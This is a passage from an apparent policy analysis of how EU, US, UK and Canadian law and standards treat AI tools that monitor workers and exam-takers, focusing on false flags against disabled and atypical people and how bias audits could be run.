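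The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) cover software that monitors and detects prohibited behavior during tests, whether in person or online. They leave out plagiarism checks on homework and exempt a system that a human proctor uses only to confirm an existing suspicion, for example about a student who keeps looking away from the screen. This exemption is worrying because some false accusations begin with a proctor's suspicion of a restless student. The law firm Faegre Drinker points out that systems that profile people can't use the exemptions, so this one may not survive a challenge.

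The same insider-threat tool might be high-risk under the draft at one company and not at another, depending on how it is used. The draft counts software that monitors or evaluates workers' behavior as high-risk, and it gives "employee risk profiling" as an example of what behavior can include. But it excludes tools that employers use "purely and exclusively" for safety or to protect property and company assets. A vendor could say that its baseline system only protects company files, but the exclusion would not apply if managers also used the system's scores to judge whether employees follow the rules. Neither category covers an AI company that monitors its customers' accounts.

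The EU AI Act's Article 4a, which the Omnibus added, already allows companies that develop high-risk systems to process sensitive data to look for bias. Organizations that use those systems may do the same under similar conditions. The article also covers AI systems that are not high-risk, so an employer whose security tool falls under the exclusion could still rely on it. But for users and for systems that are not high-risk, the article states that this permission creates no obligation to test.

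Three of its conditions affect how an employer would run an audit:

- The employer must show that synthetic or anonymized data wouldn't be sufficient. Running replay tests first would help to establish what they miss.
- Other parties may not receive or access the sensitive data. Pooled audits would therefore need each employer to calculate its own totals and share only those, and the role of an outside survey body would need legal advice.
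- The employer must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. An annual audit might have to ask staff about disability again each time.

Developers of high-risk systems must look for and correct biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. But the Act doesn't require an annual count of innocent people flagged, whether broken down by disability or not, so a developer could meet its duties with a much weaker test.

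### Disability law in the United States and Britain

American and British disability laws already apply to monitoring tools, although neither country's main disability statute mentions them. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) bars employers from using methods of administration that have the effect of discriminating against disabled people. It also restricts selection criteria that tend to screen out disabled people, unless they are job-related and consistent with business necessity. Preventing theft is a business need, but an employer's defense would be weaker if a replay test had shown that another setting catches as many thefts with fewer false flags on disabled staff.

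The ADA also requires reasonable accommodations, such as a different way of reviewing an employee's flags, unless they would cause undue hardship. Employees usually have to ask for them, so they again face the dilemma of whether to disclose a disability. Because the law limits what employers may ask about disability, an audit survey should be voluntary and its answers should stay out of personnel files. A separate provision requires organizers of professional licensing exams to offer them in a place and manner accessible to disabled people.

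New York City has required independent audits of automated employment decision tools since 2023. But the rules apply to hiring and promotion, and the required calculations cover sex, race and ethnicity, not disability.

Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, disabled people can claim indirect discrimination or discrimination arising from disability, which call for different evidence. Indirect discrimination occurs when a practice that applies to everyone puts people with a particular disability at a disadvantage and the employer can't justify it as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Group flag rates from an audit can help show that disadvantage. Discrimination arising from disability concerns how an employer treats one person, such as suspending an employee for night work that results from a disability. This claim needs no group statistics, but the employer can again defend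 its action as proportionate, and the claim fails if the employer didn't know of the disability and couldn't reasonably have known. Employers must also make reasonable adjustments for disabled employees.

Neither country's disability law protects someone merely for being new or keeping odd hours. An audit that covered only legally protected groups would miss new recruits, whose short histories should make them among the most likely to be falsely flagged.

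### Canada's accessibility standard

Accessibility Standards Canada, a government agency, has come closest to describing the problem atypical people face. Its standard *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) defines "statistical discrimination" as the harm that statistical reasoning does to people who are far from the average. According to the standard, proportional representation in the data can't fix this. A night worker, for example, is still unusual even if their records are complete and accurate.

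The standard is voluntary, but organizations that adopt it must report their systems' performance separately for disabled people and keep a public registry of harms and contested decisions. They must also work with national disability organizations to set limits on unacceptable harm, and these limits could help auditors choose a margin. When an AI system uses a camera to monitor an exam, the standard requires that blind people be able to choose a human proctor without penalty, because the system may track eye movements.

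Some of these requirements are hard to apply to security monitoring. The standard bars organizations from subjecting disabled people to AI-assisted decisions without informed consent and an equivalent alternative. An employer can't let staff opt out of theft detection just by declaring a disability, but it could guarantee that a person with relevant expertise reviews each flag before anyone acts on it.

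The standard also requires separate results for disabled people but sets no minimum sample size. An employer with 30 disabled staff could comply by publishing a rate that is almost meaningless. Accessibility Standards Canada plans to issue more precise technical guidance, which would be more useful if it included a minimum sample size and a method for pooling results across employers.
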